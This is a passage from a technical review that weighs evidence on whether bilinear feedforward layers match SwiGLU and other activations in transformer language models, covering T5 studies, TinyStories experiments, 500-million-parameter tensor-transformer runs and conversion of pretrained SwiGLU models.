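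Translation is the one task on which the bilinear layer looks clearly worse. It scored 26.53, about the same as GELU and ReLU, while SwiGLU scored 27.02. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* reports a standard deviation of 0.112 on the same language pair over ten runs of the T5 baseline. The gap of 0.49 is about three times the standard deviation this implies for the difference between two runs.

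However, the T5 team pretrained their models before training them to translate, and runs from scratch may be noisier. The translation scores also don't follow the C4 losses closely. An ungated layer with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, had a final loss of 1.850, worse than ReLU's, but scored 26.89 on translation, slightly above GEGLU. A few more translation runs would be needed to tell whether the bilinear layer is really weaker at this task.

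### What a gap of 0.01 means for these tasks

To find out whether pretraining loss predicts performance on tasks, Narang and colleagues ranked all the architectures by perplexity and by task score. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and near 0 when they have no relation. The correlation was 0.87 for SuperGLUE, 0.80 for XSum and 0.69 for WebQuestions.

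These correlations are high partly because the architectures' final losses vary so much, from 1.758 to 2.385. That spread is almost 70 times as large as the gap between the bilinear layer and SwiGLU. Lower loss can predict better scores across the whole range but still fail to predict which of two models 0.01 apart will score better.

By a rough calculation, a loss difference of 0.009 nats should have only a small effect on downstream scores. The smallest model, with 20 million parameters, had a loss of 2.385 and scored 52.34 on SuperGLUE, while the SwiGLU model had a loss of 1.789 and scored 74.21. If scores changed linearly with loss between these two models, 0.009 nats would correspond to about 0.33 points on SuperGLUE, 0.10 on XSum and 0.07 (about a quarter of one question) on WebQuestions.

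The T5 team's standard deviation for SuperGLUE is 0.416, so it would take about 13 runs of each layer for a 0.33-point difference to reach two standard errors. The ReLU and GELU models scored 2.7 points apart on SuperGLUE even though they ended with the same loss, 1.838.

Tay and colleagues found similar swings in larger models when they compared ordinary transformers with versions that use a GEGLU-style gate. At about 740 million parameters, the gated model had a lower loss, 1.56 against 1.61, but also a lower SuperGLUE score, 74.3 against 78.3. At about 2.9 billion, the losses were equal and the gated model had the higher SuperGLUE score, 82.9 against 81.5. A real effect of gating would be unlikely to reverse like this, so noise in fine-tuning is the more likely explanation.

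Loss can also be a systematically misleading guide to accuracy, but this seems to be mainly a problem with changes to attention. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, which updated the study in 2026 using models of 1.2 and 3 billion parameters, includes an attention layer that replaces softmax with a sigmoid. At 1.2 billion parameters, this layer raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on 12 tasks by 16 percentage points. Changes to the feedforward layer affected accuracy much less. GEGLU was indistinguishable from SwiGLU, and ungated squared ReLU scored half a point higher than SwiGLU, which wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The update did not include a bilinear layer.

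On this evidence, a model of this size would probably do about as well with bilinear layers as with SwiGLU on most language tasks, except possibly translation.

### The same codebase and a shared author

The 2021 study is a new set of runs but not a fully independent replication. Shazeer is one of its authors, and according to its statement of contributions, he implemented the activation functions and ran the initial baselines. Narang ran the pretraining and fine-tuning experiments, which used the T5 library, as Shazeer's 2020 experiments had.

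The study's main finding was that the changes that helped were mostly minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase used for the tests. Narang and colleagues count new activation functions among the minor changes, but Shazeer's gated layers also came from that codebase. They concluded that improvements often don't carry over to other implementations, and recommended testing new ones in "multiple completely disparate codebases".

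The bilinear layer's lead over GELU is probably more exposed to this problem than its gap to SwiGLU. If something in the T5 code favored gated layers, it would help the bilinear layer and SwiGLU alike, so most of the effect would cancel in the difference between their losses. A problem specific to the bilinear layer would still distort that difference. For example, if the initial weights suited SwiGLU better, both studies would have put the bilinear layer at the same disadvantage, and comparing their results would not reveal it.

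The study also doesn't show how much tuning would help the bilinear layer. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without special settings, and they tuned only one architecture, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Two of the 25 configurations they tried beat the original, and the best lowered the loss after 65,536 steps from 2.40 to 2.265. That improvement came from using fewer repetitions and a slightly larger model, so a bilinear layer wouldn't gain as much from a better learning rate. But the improvement was about 15 times the final gap between the bilinear layer and SwiGLU, so a small fraction of it could close the gap or double it, depending on which layer gained more from tuning.

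## Small models trained on TinyStories, 2024 and 2025

Both Google comparisons used T5. Interpretability researchers have since compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU in decoder-only models, which predict each token from the preceding text. They trained the models on TinyStories, a corpus of about two million short children's stories generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The language is simple enough for very small models to write coherent stories, so experiments need little compute.

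### Equal epochs and equal time

Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with a d_model of 512, a hidden width of 2,048 and about 30 million parameters. They compared three types of gated layer at this width, so the weight counts match. The table gives the losses after equal numbers of epochs (passes through the data) and after equal training time.

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
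| Loss after equal epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Perplexity after equal epochs | 3.81 | 3.79 | 3.75 |
| Loss after equal time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

After the same number of epochs, the bilinear model's loss is 0.016 nats higher than SwiGLU's, which makes its perplexity 1.6% higher. Shazeer found the same gap in his short runs and a slightly smaller one, 0.012 nats, in his long runs. After the same training time, the three layers have almost the same loss.

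The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs. Pearce and colleagues list a TinyStories training recipe of five epochs, or about 2 billion tokens. If they used it for this comparison, SwiGLU needed about 120 million fewer tokens.

The true difference in data efficiency is probably greater than 6%. In that recipe the learning rate falls linearly over the run, and loss tends to drop quickly as the learning rate approaches zero. A model 94% of the way through a run therefore has a higher loss than the same model at the end of a run planned to be 6% shorter. Pearce and colleagues don't say which of these they measured, but a fall of 0.016 nats over the last 6% of training is steep, which suggests that they read the figure off a single loss curve.

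Loshchilov and Ginsburg's exponent implies that making up a difference of 1.2% (from 1.337 to 1.321) would take about 25% more compute. They measured that exponent on much larger models and different text, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the 6% is closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate.

### Why the gap closed at equal time

SwiGLU led after the same number of epochs but tied after the same training time, so its epochs must have taken roughly 6% longer. The likely cause is memory traffic rather than the extra arithmetic, because graphics processors can often calculate faster than they can read and write data in memory.

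In a simple implementation of SwiGLU, the processor computes xW and writes it to memory. It then reads xW back, applies Swish and writes the result. It then reads that result and xV, multiplies them and writes the product. A bilinear layer skips the Swish step. With the listed batch of 512 sequences of 256 tokens, each layer has about 268 million hidden values, and SwiGLU needs an extra read and write for each. SwiGLU also needs extra work in the backward pass, which computes the gradients for training.

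A fused kernel, a GPU program that performs several steps before writing results to memory, avoids most of this extra data movement. It can read xW and xV once, apply Swish, multiply and write only the product, so SwiGLU moves about as much data as a bilinear layer. Pearce and colleagues warn in a footnote that fusing kernels may change their result. Fusion would probably restore most of SwiGLU's lead.

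At the same model size, *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* reports that an experimental activation without a fused kernel reduced training throughput by 10.5% and raised peak memory use by 18.8% compared with SwiGLU.

The share of time saved by dropping the activation should also shrink as models get wider, because the work in the matrix multiplications grows with the square of the width, while the number of activations grows only linearly. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) timed a single gated layer with and without Swish. On batches of 2,048 inputs, Swish added 6.4% to the time at a width of 512, 2.0% at 1,024 and 1.8% at 2,048. Narang and colleagues' larger T5 models likewise trained only 1.7% faster with bilinear layers.

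The equal-time comparison may also have been unfair to SwiGLU. If Pearce and colleagues measured SwiGLU's loss when the bilinear model finished training, SwiGLU had not yet completed its learning-rate schedule. A fair test would shorten SwiGLU's schedule by about 6%. By Loshchilov and Ginsburg's exponent, this would raise its loss by only about 0.004 nats, to 1.325, and the bilinear model's loss would still be 0.012 nats higher.

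Pearce and colleagues conclude that bilinear layers have little disadvantage if data is abundant. Their conclusion holds only if the speed advantage is real and persists in larger models with well-optimized code, and both conditions seem doubtful.

### Missing baselines

The table includes no ungated layers, so it can't show whether bilinear layers outperform ordinary GELU or ReLU layers. Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that these experiments support Shazeer's finding that bilinear layers beat ordinary ReLU layers, but the only ReLU model in the table is gated.

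*Weight-based Decomposition*, the workshop version of June 2024, contains the nearest evidence. It reports in an appendix that bilinear layers outperformed ReLU layers with the same number of parameters in "limited experiments". It gives no losses and warns that all the claims in the appendix rest on superficial tests. The result is probably right, since it agrees with both T5 studies, but it adds very little to them.

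The table also has no error bars. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* includes three runs each of two gated layers at 30 million parameters, with standard deviations of 0.0002 and 0.0038 nats. Even with the larger standard deviation, the bilinear layer's gap of 0.016 to SwiGLU would be about three standard deviations of the difference between two runs, so it is probably real. ReGLU's lead of 0.005 over the bilinear layer could easily be due to chance.

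Pearce and colleagues add that the results held "across all sizes we tried", but they don't list the sizes or the losses. Losses at even two or three more sizes would have given some indication of whether the gap changes with scale.

They also trained two larger bilinear models, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, on about 32 billion tokens of FineWeb, a corpus of cleaned web text. They used these models to test whether a few eigenvectors can approximate the features inside a language model. They report no loss for either model, and no SwiGLU model trained in the same way. The model card for the larger one, *FW Medium* by tdooms, gives no loss either, and it lists the training corpus as FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages.

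The two models show that bilinear transformers of this size can train on tens of billions of tokens and remain useful for research, but not how their perplexity compares with that of SwiGLU or GELU models. Anyone could measure their loss on new text, but the result would mean little without a matching SwiGLU model to compare it with. Pearce and colleagues also converted a pretrained SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters into a bilinear one, which is a different test from training both kinds from scratch.

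### The SQS gate

Abohwo and Mosen wanted a layer that matched SwiGLU's performance but kept the bilinear layer's readable weights. They were concerned that a product of two projections has very small gradients for small inputs and very large ones for large inputs. Their solution, Signed Quadratic Shrink or SQS, passes the gate through this function:

SQS(z) = (z − c·sign(z)) / (1 + λ|z|), with c = 0.01 and λ = 0.5

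A gate value of 1 becomes 0.66 and a value of 10 becomes about 1.67, with a ceiling of 2. Negative values mirror positive ones, so the gate keeps its sign, as in a bilinear layer. Unlike in a bilinear layer, it can't grow without limit.

The drawback is that no fixed matrix describes the layer exactly any more. Abohwo and Mosen still computed eigenvectors from the weights of small image classifiers, and found that the most important ones had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of bilinear models (1 would mean identical directions). This suggests that the weights have a similar structure, but the eigenvectors no longer describe the whole computation.

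The paper's language test trains a four-layer transformer on TinyStories with each of five gates. The table shows the losses at each quarter of training and the reported final perplexity. The paper labels two of the gates simply "ReLU" and "GELU", but both are gated layers.

| Layer | Loss at 25% | Loss at 50% | Loss at 75% | Final loss | Reported perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 2.1177 | 1.9952 | 1.9483 | 1.9065 | 7.80 |
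| ReGLU | 2.1264 | 1.9958 | 1.9434 | 1.9021 | 7.65 |
| GEGLU | 2.1257 | 1.9980 | 1.9471 | 1.9061 | 7.80 |
| SwiGLU | 2.1227 | 1.9945 | 1.9456 | 1.9042 | 7.73 |
| SQS | 2.1327 | 1.9939 | 1.9434 | 1.9020 | 7.63 |

The bilinear layer has the highest final loss, but it is only 0.0023 nats above SwiGLU and 0.0045 above SQS. A quarter of the way through training, it had the lowest loss of the five. GEGLU's final loss is level with the bilinear layer's, whereas in Shazeer's final results GEGLU was at least as good as SwiGLU. Abohwo and Mosen averaged their image results over five runs but don't mention repeating the language runs, and differences this small are well within the usual noise. These results therefore don't establish a ranking of the five gates, or that SQS is better than a bilinear layer for language modelling.

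The write-up also has inconsistencies. It reports a perplexity of 7.80 alongside a loss of 1.9065, which corresponds to a perplexity of 6.73. The loss and perplexity columns may come from different text, such as training and held-out stories, in which case the bilinear model's held-out perplexity is about 0.9% higher than SwiGLU's. The number of epochs is three in the main text and 20 in the table of settings.

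The small feedforward layers also make any effect of the gate hard to see. Their hidden width is 128, the same as d_model, whereas Pearce and colleagues used a hidden width four times d_model. Each feedforward layer therefore has 49,152 weights, fewer than the 65,536 in a standard attention layer of that width. In Pearce and colleagues' model, the feedforward layers have three times as many weights as the attention layers. If the feedforward layers contribute less to the model, changing their activation should matter less.

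The bilinear layer did worse on images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, its test loss was 0.143, about twice SwiGLU's 0.073, although both classified 97.8% of the digits correctly. The argument for replacing the bilinear layer with SQS depends more on results like these than on the language runs.

### A character-level comparison

*TriPLU* (Zhang, 2026) repeated the comparison with three seeds, using two-layer models with 282,240 parameters trained on the first million bytes of TinyStories to predict one character at a time. The average loss was 1.1026 for the bilinear model and 1.1017 for SwiGLU. This gap of 0.0009 is far too small to detect, since SwiGLU's runs had a standard deviation of 0.0133. A token usually covers several characters, so both the gap and the noise would be several times larger per token.

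The bilinear model trained only 1% faster, even though its d_model was just 96. The 6% slowdown implied by Pearce and colleagues' results evidently doesn't apply to all small models, and probably depends a lot on the software and hardware.

Zhang also tested a plain GELU layer with a similar number of parameters, but only on strings of arithmetic such as "7 * 8 =". The losses were 0.8945 for GELU, 0.8725 for the bilinear layer and 0.8711 for SwiGLU. The bilinear layer achieved most of SwiGLU's improvement over GELU, as it did in T5, though arithmetic strings are a poor substitute for language.

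Zhang mainly studies a layer that multiplies three projections instead of two, but the results show that the learning rate can change which layer does better. In models with 7 million parameters, the three-way product beat SwiGLU by 0.031 bits per byte at a learning rate of 0.00001 but trailed it by 0.054 at 0.001. Zhang did not run this test on bilinear layers, which should be less sensitive because they multiply only two projections. Still, both Pearce et al. and Abohwo and Mosen used a single learning rate, 0.001, and neither paper reports tuning it for each type of layer.

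### Children's stories and ordinary text

TinyStories is far easier to predict than web text. The stories use a small vocabulary and contain few facts, so they are a weak test of whether a bilinear layer can store knowledge as well as SwiGLU does. Pearce and colleagues simplified the task further by lowercasing the text and using a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

*Weight-based Decomposition* found that about 15% of the training stories in TinyStories were duplicates and that about 30% of the validation stories also appeared in the training set. A layer that memorizes better would therefore get an unfair advantage. Pearce and colleagues removed the duplicates. Abohwo and Mosen don't mention doing so, although their models are probably too small to memorize much.

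Some evidence suggests that differences between feedforward layers carry over from TinyStories to other text. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced GELU in an ungated layer with a curve learned from one corpus. They then froze the curve and trained new models with it on other corpora, including Shakespeare, Wikipedia and computer code. The perplexities varied very little with the corpus used to learn the curve.

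Teney and colleagues also measured the effect of removing the activation from an ungated layer. In four-layer models, this raised the loss on FineWeb from 3.87 to 4.05 and the corresponding figure on TinyStories from 1.53 to 1.73. They label the TinyStories figures as perplexities, but the values look more like losses, since a perplexity of 1.53 would be surprisingly low for a model that predicts only 65% of tokens correctly. If they are losses, removing the activation adds about as many nats on TinyStories (0.20) as on FineWeb (0.18), even though the total loss on TinyStories is less than half as large.

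Teney and colleagues did not test bilinear layers, and removing the activation from a gated layer does much less damage than removing it from an ungated one, because the multiplication remains. But if the pattern holds for gated layers too, Pearce and colleagues' gap of 0.016 nats is a reasonable first guess for a small model trained on web text. It is also close to the final gaps in the T5 studies, which used web text. The guess may not hold for larger decoder-only models, since *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that bilinear and SwiGLU layers were "basically the same" at about 500 million parameters on FineWeb.

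## Training runs at 500 million parameters, 2026

The TinyStories results come from models with about 30 million parameters or fewer. In 2026 Logan Riggs, an independent interpretability researcher, trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb and described them in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. Two had bilinear feedforward layers and two had SwiGLU feedforward layers. In each pair, one model used ordinary attention and the other used bilinear attention.

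Riggs changed the attention because he wants to analyze whole models from their weights. A bilinear layer is a small tensor network, a computation that only multiplies and adds arrays of numbers, and a stack of tensor networks is itself a tensor network. A stack that includes ordinary attention is not, because ordinary attention contains a softmax. Riggs's headline figure of about 4% more training data is mostly due to replacing the softmax rather than to the bilinear layers.

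### How bilinear attention works

In ordinary attention, each token has a query vector and each earlier token has a key vector. The dot product of the two is a score. Softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer uses them to average information from the earlier tokens. Bilinear attention computes two sets of scores, each with its own query and key matrices, and multiplies them together:

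Bilinear attention pattern: (xQ₁K₁ᵀxᵀ) ⊙ (xQ₂K₂ᵀxᵀ), where each row of x is one token's vector

Suppose two earlier tokens have scores of 2 and 1. Softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If their scores in the second set are 1 and −1, bilinear attention gives them weights of 2 and −1 before any rescaling. The layer then subtracts the second token's information instead of adding a little of it.

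Softmax attention takes the exponential of each score s, which expands into 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 and so on, and then divides by the sum of the exponentials. In the experiments in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025), language models that replaced this division with a vector normalization had almost exactly the same loss as softmax models, while those that replaced it with a learned gate did slightly worse. The exact form of the division therefore doesn't seem to matter much. Bilinear attention keeps only a product of two scores, and it probably loses more by dropping the other powers than by dropping the division.

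In return, the layer can keep a running sum over the earlier tokens instead of comparing each new token with all of them. This works because the product (q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂) equals a single dot product between two longer vectors. One contains every product of an entry of q₁ with an entry of q₂, and the other contains the same products for k₁ and k₂. The number of operations then grows linearly with sequence length instead of quadratically, but also with the cube of d_h, the number of entries in each query.

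The shortcut saves arithmetic once the sequence is longer than d_h² tokens, which is 16,384 tokens for a d_h of 128. Riggs writes 1,600, which must be a slip because his own calculation gives 1.6 × 10⁴. He also points out that the attention matrix can't have a rank above d_h², whereas a softmax matrix can have full rank. This limit only restricts the model on sequences longer than d_h², the same sequences on which the shortcut saves arithmetic.

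### Two replacements, two costs

Riggs compared models by how many batches of data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Bilinear and SwiGLU feedforward layers performed about equally, while switching to bilinear attention required slightly more data. The variant with both replacements needed about 4% more batches. Nearly all of that increase came from the attention, since changing the feedforward layer made almost no difference. The 4% therefore isn't comparable with the 6% that Pearce and colleagues found on TinyStories, which came from bilinear layers alone.

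One commenter found the extra data surprising, because they expected a layer with two input projections to hold more information than a layer with one. Riggs answered by citing Shazeer's table, in which all the gated layers did beat the ungated ones. That result isn't relevant to the 4%, because SwiGLU also has two input projections. None of the four models had an ungated GELU or ReLU layer, so these runs can't show how much better bilinear layers are than those older designs.

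In the 2021 T5 runs, the bilinear model's loss fell by about 0.117 nats with each doubling of the number of steps. If Riggs's models improved at that rate, 4% more data was worth about 0.007 nats, and a gap of 0.012 nats between bilinear layers and SwiGLU, as in Shazeer's long runs, would have appeared as about 7% more data. Pearce and colleagues' results imply about 4.5%. Both figures are at least as large as the 4% difference Riggs did notice, so his result suggests that the gap at this size was smaller than in T5.

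Noise makes this uncertain, since he trained each combination only once. Comparing the two layers under both kinds of attention helps a little, because it makes the standard error of the average difference equal to the standard deviation of a single run. If that standard deviation is 0.0082 nats, as in the 300-million-parameter runs described earlier, it corresponds to about 5% of the data, and noise could easily have hidden a real gap of 0.012 nats. If it is 0.003 nats, the upper end of the range for the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, it corresponds to about 2% of the data, and a gap of 0.012 nats should have been visible.

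The 4% figure for attention is equally uncertain, since it would be less than one standard error with the larger noise figure. The runs provide better evidence against a large penalty for bilinear layers. A gap of 0.03 nats would have required about 19% more data to close, which is too much to describe the results as basically the same.

Riggs published his code and trained models, so others can check the losses, but some of the labels are easy to misread. Files marked "sqrd_attn" contain bilinear attention, and a layer listed in a configuration as both bilinear and gated is a SwiGLU layer. He spent about $500 on all of his experiments, so repeating runs with a few different seeds would not be expensive.

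### Extra weights and unequal speed

Bilinear attention needs a second query matrix and a second key matrix in each layer. One of the models on Riggs's list has 18 layers and a d_model of 1,152, so the extra matrices add about 48 million weights in total. This agrees with his estimate that the models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters. The comparison between bilinear and SwiGLU layers doesn't have this difference in parameter count.

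The 4% figure understates the disadvantage of bilinear attention because the model using it has 10% more weights. That model does roughly 10% more arithmetic per token, so training it on 4% more data takes about 14% more arithmetic in total. If it had been cut to the size of the standard model, it would probably have needed more than 4% extra data.

Riggs tried differential attention as a fairer baseline, since it also uses two sets of queries and keys but subtracts one softmax pattern from the other. Its inventors reported that it needed about 36% fewer tokens than ordinary attention, but in Riggs's runs it did 100% worse. He suspected a scaling problem, badly chosen hyperparameters or a bug, so this baseline doesn't show how much the extra weights helped.

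The 4% also excludes differences in running time. Ordinary attention ran much faster in these experiments because it used an optimized GPU program, while the bilinear version had none. Riggs therefore counted steps and treated them all as equally fast. One commenter suggested having Claude Opus 4.5 write a faster program for bilinear attention, which would have allowed a direct test of this assumption. With the hardware and software Riggs used, the increase in running time was well above 4%.

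After weighing these problems, Riggs estimated that his attention variant is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. The pessimistic end is close to the 14% figure above. The optimistic end depends on things he had not tried, such as better designs and using the shortcut on very long sequences. He called his version the second-dumbest available, after squaring a single set of scores.

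Later in 2026 Riggs described tensor transformers as conservatively 90% as efficient as normal ones, which means about 11% more training for the same result. This figure again covers both the bilinear layers and the attention replacement. He doesn't divide it between them, but in his 500-million-parameter runs nearly all of the penalty came from attention. A model with bilinear layers and softmax attention avoids most of this penalty, but can't be treated as one tensor network. That property has been hard to use so far. Riggs said in the same discussion that he could not yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters).

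Even the 500-million-parameter models were not quite tensor networks. Riggs told a commenter that he normalized the queries and keys, which a tensor network can't represent. Removing this step might make training less stable, and the 4% figure doesn't include any effect of that.

### The smaller runs and a tuned codebase

Riggs had started with models about the size of GPT-2 small, where the tensor variants did much worse. Riggs attributed the gap to the codebase, an older version of *Modded-NanoGPT*, and doubted that the variants catch up as models grow.

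Contributors to *Modded-NanoGPT* compete to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb as fast as possible with eight NVIDIA H100 processors. The GPT-2 reproduction that set the target took 45 minutes, and one version of *Modded-NanoGPT* reaches it in 2 minutes and 20 seconds. Over many rounds, the contributors settled on a learning rate, squared ReLU layers, normalized queries and keys, and output projections that start at zero. They selected these because they helped a small model with softmax attention reach that one target faster.

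A new architecture in this codebase therefore uses settings chosen for the baseline it competes with, which many people have spent months improving. Even late in that process, one contributor cut the number of steps by 2.3%, from 3,325 to 3,250, just by choosing better hyperparameters. That saving is more than half of Riggs's 4%.

At 500 million parameters the settings suit the baseline less well, so its unfair advantage should shrink. The tensor variants would then appear to catch up even if their real disadvantage stayed the same. Differential attention had worked well elsewhere but performed very poorly here, which fits this explanation, although a bug would explain it too.

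*Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* also suggests that an unfamiliar architecture can improve a great deal in this codebase once someone works on it. This fork replaces softmax attention with RWKV-7, a recurrent design with a fixed-size state. Its latest run, which used separate learning rates for different groups of weights, reached the target in 3,200 steps, compared with 5,100 for an older run. The code also changed between the two runs, so tuning may not account for all of the improvement.

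Riggs did not run such a search for his own variants. When a commenter asked how he had set the initial weights, he said he had used the codebase's defaults, which he called "kind of weird". A sweep of learning rates and initial scales at the small size would directly test his explanation. If the tensor variants stayed far behind after tuning, the improvement at 500 million parameters would look more like a real effect of size.

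The bias should be weaker in the comparison between bilinear layers and SwiGLU, because the codebase was tuned for squared ReLU rather than for either of them. Its settings could still suit one better than the other, since the two layers' initial outputs differ in size.

### Untying squared ReLU

Michael Bukatin and a collaborator tried another product of two projections in the same codebase. Squared ReLU multiplies max(0, xW) by itself. They gave the two factors separate weights:

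Untied squared ReLU: (ReLU(xWₐ) ⊙ ReLU(xW_b))W₂

If Wₐ and W_b are equal, this is squared ReLU. Removing both ReLUs makes it a bilinear layer. The model had 124 million parameters and trained for 1,750 steps.

The first version kept the baseline's hidden width of 3,072, which gave each feedforward layer 50% more weights. It almost reached the baseline's loss but took about 18% longer per step. A commenter called a comparison without matched weight counts very unfair and recommended switching from the speedrun code to a plain transformer, with the learning rate and initial scale tuned for each layer. The experimenters agreed that a sweep would be fairer. They had chosen the codebase because it is widely used and they had hoped to make it faster.

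Two additional runs used a hidden width of 2,048, which matches the baseline's weight count. Wₐ and W_b started out unrelated in one run and almost identical in the other.

| Feedforward layer | Hidden width | Weights per layer | Loss after 1,750 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared ReLU | 3,072 | 4.72 million | 3.5919 |
| Untied, unrelated start | 2,048 | 4.72 million | 3.6065 |
| Untied, near-identical start | 2,048 | 4.72 million | 3.6034 |

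The two untied runs finished 0.0146 and 0.0115 nats behind. They differ by only 0.003, which suggests that the deficit is real, but changing only the seed has shifted the training loss of models this size by more than 0.01. The untied layer was also slightly slower, at 105 milliseconds per step against 100, although the runs used different software versions.

The wider version can represent everything that squared ReLU can and has more weights, so with ideal training it should do at least as well. It didn't do better, which suggests a problem with training rather than with what the layer can express. One likely cause is that the training settings were tuned for the baseline, as Riggs would predict.

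The ReLUs may be another. A squared ReLU unit is active for about half of its inputs. An untied unit is active only when both projections are positive, which happens about a quarter of the time if they are unrelated. Inactive units output zero and get no gradient from that input. During training, the cosine similarity between Wₐ and W_b rose from about 0 to 0.77, which would make the units active roughly 39% of the time if the inputs pointed equally in all directions. When the two matrices started with a similarity of 0.999, their similarity fell, so training doesn't seem to push it toward one particular value.

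This deficit doesn't predict the deficit of bilinear layers, which have no ReLUs and so no inactive units. The result also doesn't show that gates are worse than squared ReLU in general, since SwiGLU had the lower loss in Loshchilov and Ginsburg's largest model. The experiment supports Riggs's explanation but doesn't confirm it. The deficit of 0.012 to 0.015 nats is about the same size as the gaps between bilinear layers and SwiGLU in the T5 and TinyStories experiments, so tuning could change the loss by as much as those gaps.

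Another commenter worried that multiplying two projections could make the values explode. The experimenters replied that their baseline already squared its values, so it would have the same problem. The commenter agreed this is fine if the network normalizes each layer's inputs, as transformers normally do.

### Do bilinear transformers "perform comparably"?

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses Riggs's runs as evidence that transformers with bilinear layers and bilinear attention "perform comparably to standard transformers on natural language tasks". Riggs is one of the paper's two senior authors. The paper introduces tensor similarity, which measures from the weights alone how closely two tensor networks compute the same function. The claim about performance matters because the method works only on tensor networks.

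The paper does not report losses for both kinds of transformer. It supports the claim by citing earlier work, including Sharkey's note, Pearce and colleagues, and Riggs. Sharkey relied on Shazeer's results and trained no language models for the comparison. Pearce and colleagues compared feedforward layers but kept ordinary attention. Most of the evidence for the complete bilinear transformer therefore comes from Riggs's four single runs.

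Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a language model with two layers of bilinear attention and about 2.9 million parameters, nearly three quarters of which are in the input and output embeddings. It has no feedforward layers, so it can't be used to compare bilinear gated linear units with SwiGLU or GELU. They trained it on about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, to see whether tensor similarity could follow changes during training. There was no softmax model to compare it with.

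Their discussion of limitations is more careful. They write that relying on tensor networks would matter most if these models can't match standard architectures, because developers would then have no reason to adopt them at scale. Even then, they argue, tensor networks would be useful for testing interpretability methods. They also say the evidence shows that such models "can be in the same league" as leading architectures, which fits Riggs's results better than a claim of equal performance.

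One of their toy experiments shows that a bilinear layer can fail badly without the rest of a transformer around it. They trained single bilinear layers to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers. Accuracy exceeded 90% on three kinds of input that weren't symmetric around zero, but never got meaningfully above 50% on six kinds that were.

Flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of both projections, so their product and the layer's answer stay the same. But the second-largest number in the original list becomes the second-smallest after the flip, so the correct answer changes, and the layer's answer can be correct for at most one of the two lists.

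A transformer can work around this. Each block adds the feedforward layer's output to its input, so later layers still receive the original signs. Adding a constant 1 to the layer's input also helps, because the products then include linear terms as well as quadratic ones. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues include such a constant in their general definition of a bilinear layer but left biases out of the toy model.

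## Converting a pretrained SwiGLU model to bilinear layers

All the bilinear models compared so far were trained from scratch, which takes a lot of compute at the size of current language models. Researchers who want to study a capable bilinear model would rather start from an open SwiGLU model. Pearce and colleagues converted a SwiGLU model by fine-tuning it, and its loss ended only about 0.05 nats above that of an unconverted model with the same extra training. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a later survey, states that getting a bilinear layer "requires training from scratch", which this result contradicts.

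### Lowering β to zero

The method lowers β, which sets how sharply Swish switches on, from its usual value of 1 to 0. At 0, Swish(z) equals z/2, so the layer becomes a bilinear layer multiplied by one half. Halving W₂ absorbs that factor. The conversion adds no new weights, but the existing ones need further training to adjust to the new function.

| Gate value | Swish at β = 1 | Swish at β = 0.5 | Swish at β = 0 |
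|---|---|---|---|
| z = 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1 |
| z = −2 | −0.238 | −0.538 | −1 |

Both gate outputs fall by 0.762, but the change matters more for the negative one, which SwiGLU keeps close to zero. If the unit's other projection is 3, the unit's output goes from −0.71 to −3. Units that contributed little on such inputs now contribute a lot, and the rest of the network has to learn to compensate.

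Lowering β from 1 to 0 at a steady rate changes the units with the largest gate values very late and quite suddenly. For a gate value of 2, 39% of the total change happens in the first half of the schedule, as β falls from 1 to 0.5. For a gate value of 10, only about 1% happens by then, and almost half happens as β falls from 0.1 to 0. A schedule that lowers β more slowly near zero might work better.

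It isn't clear whether lowering β gradually helps. *Weight-based Decomposition*, the workshop version of the work, compared a run that set β to 0 immediately with one that lowered it linearly over the whole run of about 105 million tokens. Both ended at the same loss. But the gradual run became fully bilinear only at the end, so it had less time to adapt to bilinear layers. Gradual lowering may have helped enough to make up for this.

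### Could the layers be converted without training?

Pearce and colleagues describe the conversion in an appendix titled "Your transformer is secretly bilinear". The title isn't literally true, because the conversion requires fine-tuning and can't be done just by fitting a bilinear layer to each SwiGLU layer.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, tested a limited version of this conversion on three small pretrained models, one of which, llama-160m, uses SwiGLU. He fitted the best linear map from each feedforward layer's recorded inputs to its outputs, then added a rank-16 bilinear term to explain the remainder. Across all 36 layers, the median gain was less than one percentage point of the output's variance. The largest gain in the SwiGLU model was 7.8 points. In another of its layers, the linear map left 61% of the variance unexplained, and the bilinear term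 recovered only 0.4 points.

This shows that a few products of input features can't replace a trained SwiGLU layer. It is much weaker evidence about a full bilinear layer, which in llama-160m would have 3,072 hidden units, each computing its own product.

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives formulas for the best polynomial approximation to a gated or ungated feedforward layer, assuming normally distributed inputs. The approximations explained a large share of the variance in simple image classifiers. The paper suggests using them on transformers but doesn't test this, so fine-tuning is the only method of fully bilinear conversion whose language-modelling loss has been measured.

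### The TinyLlama run

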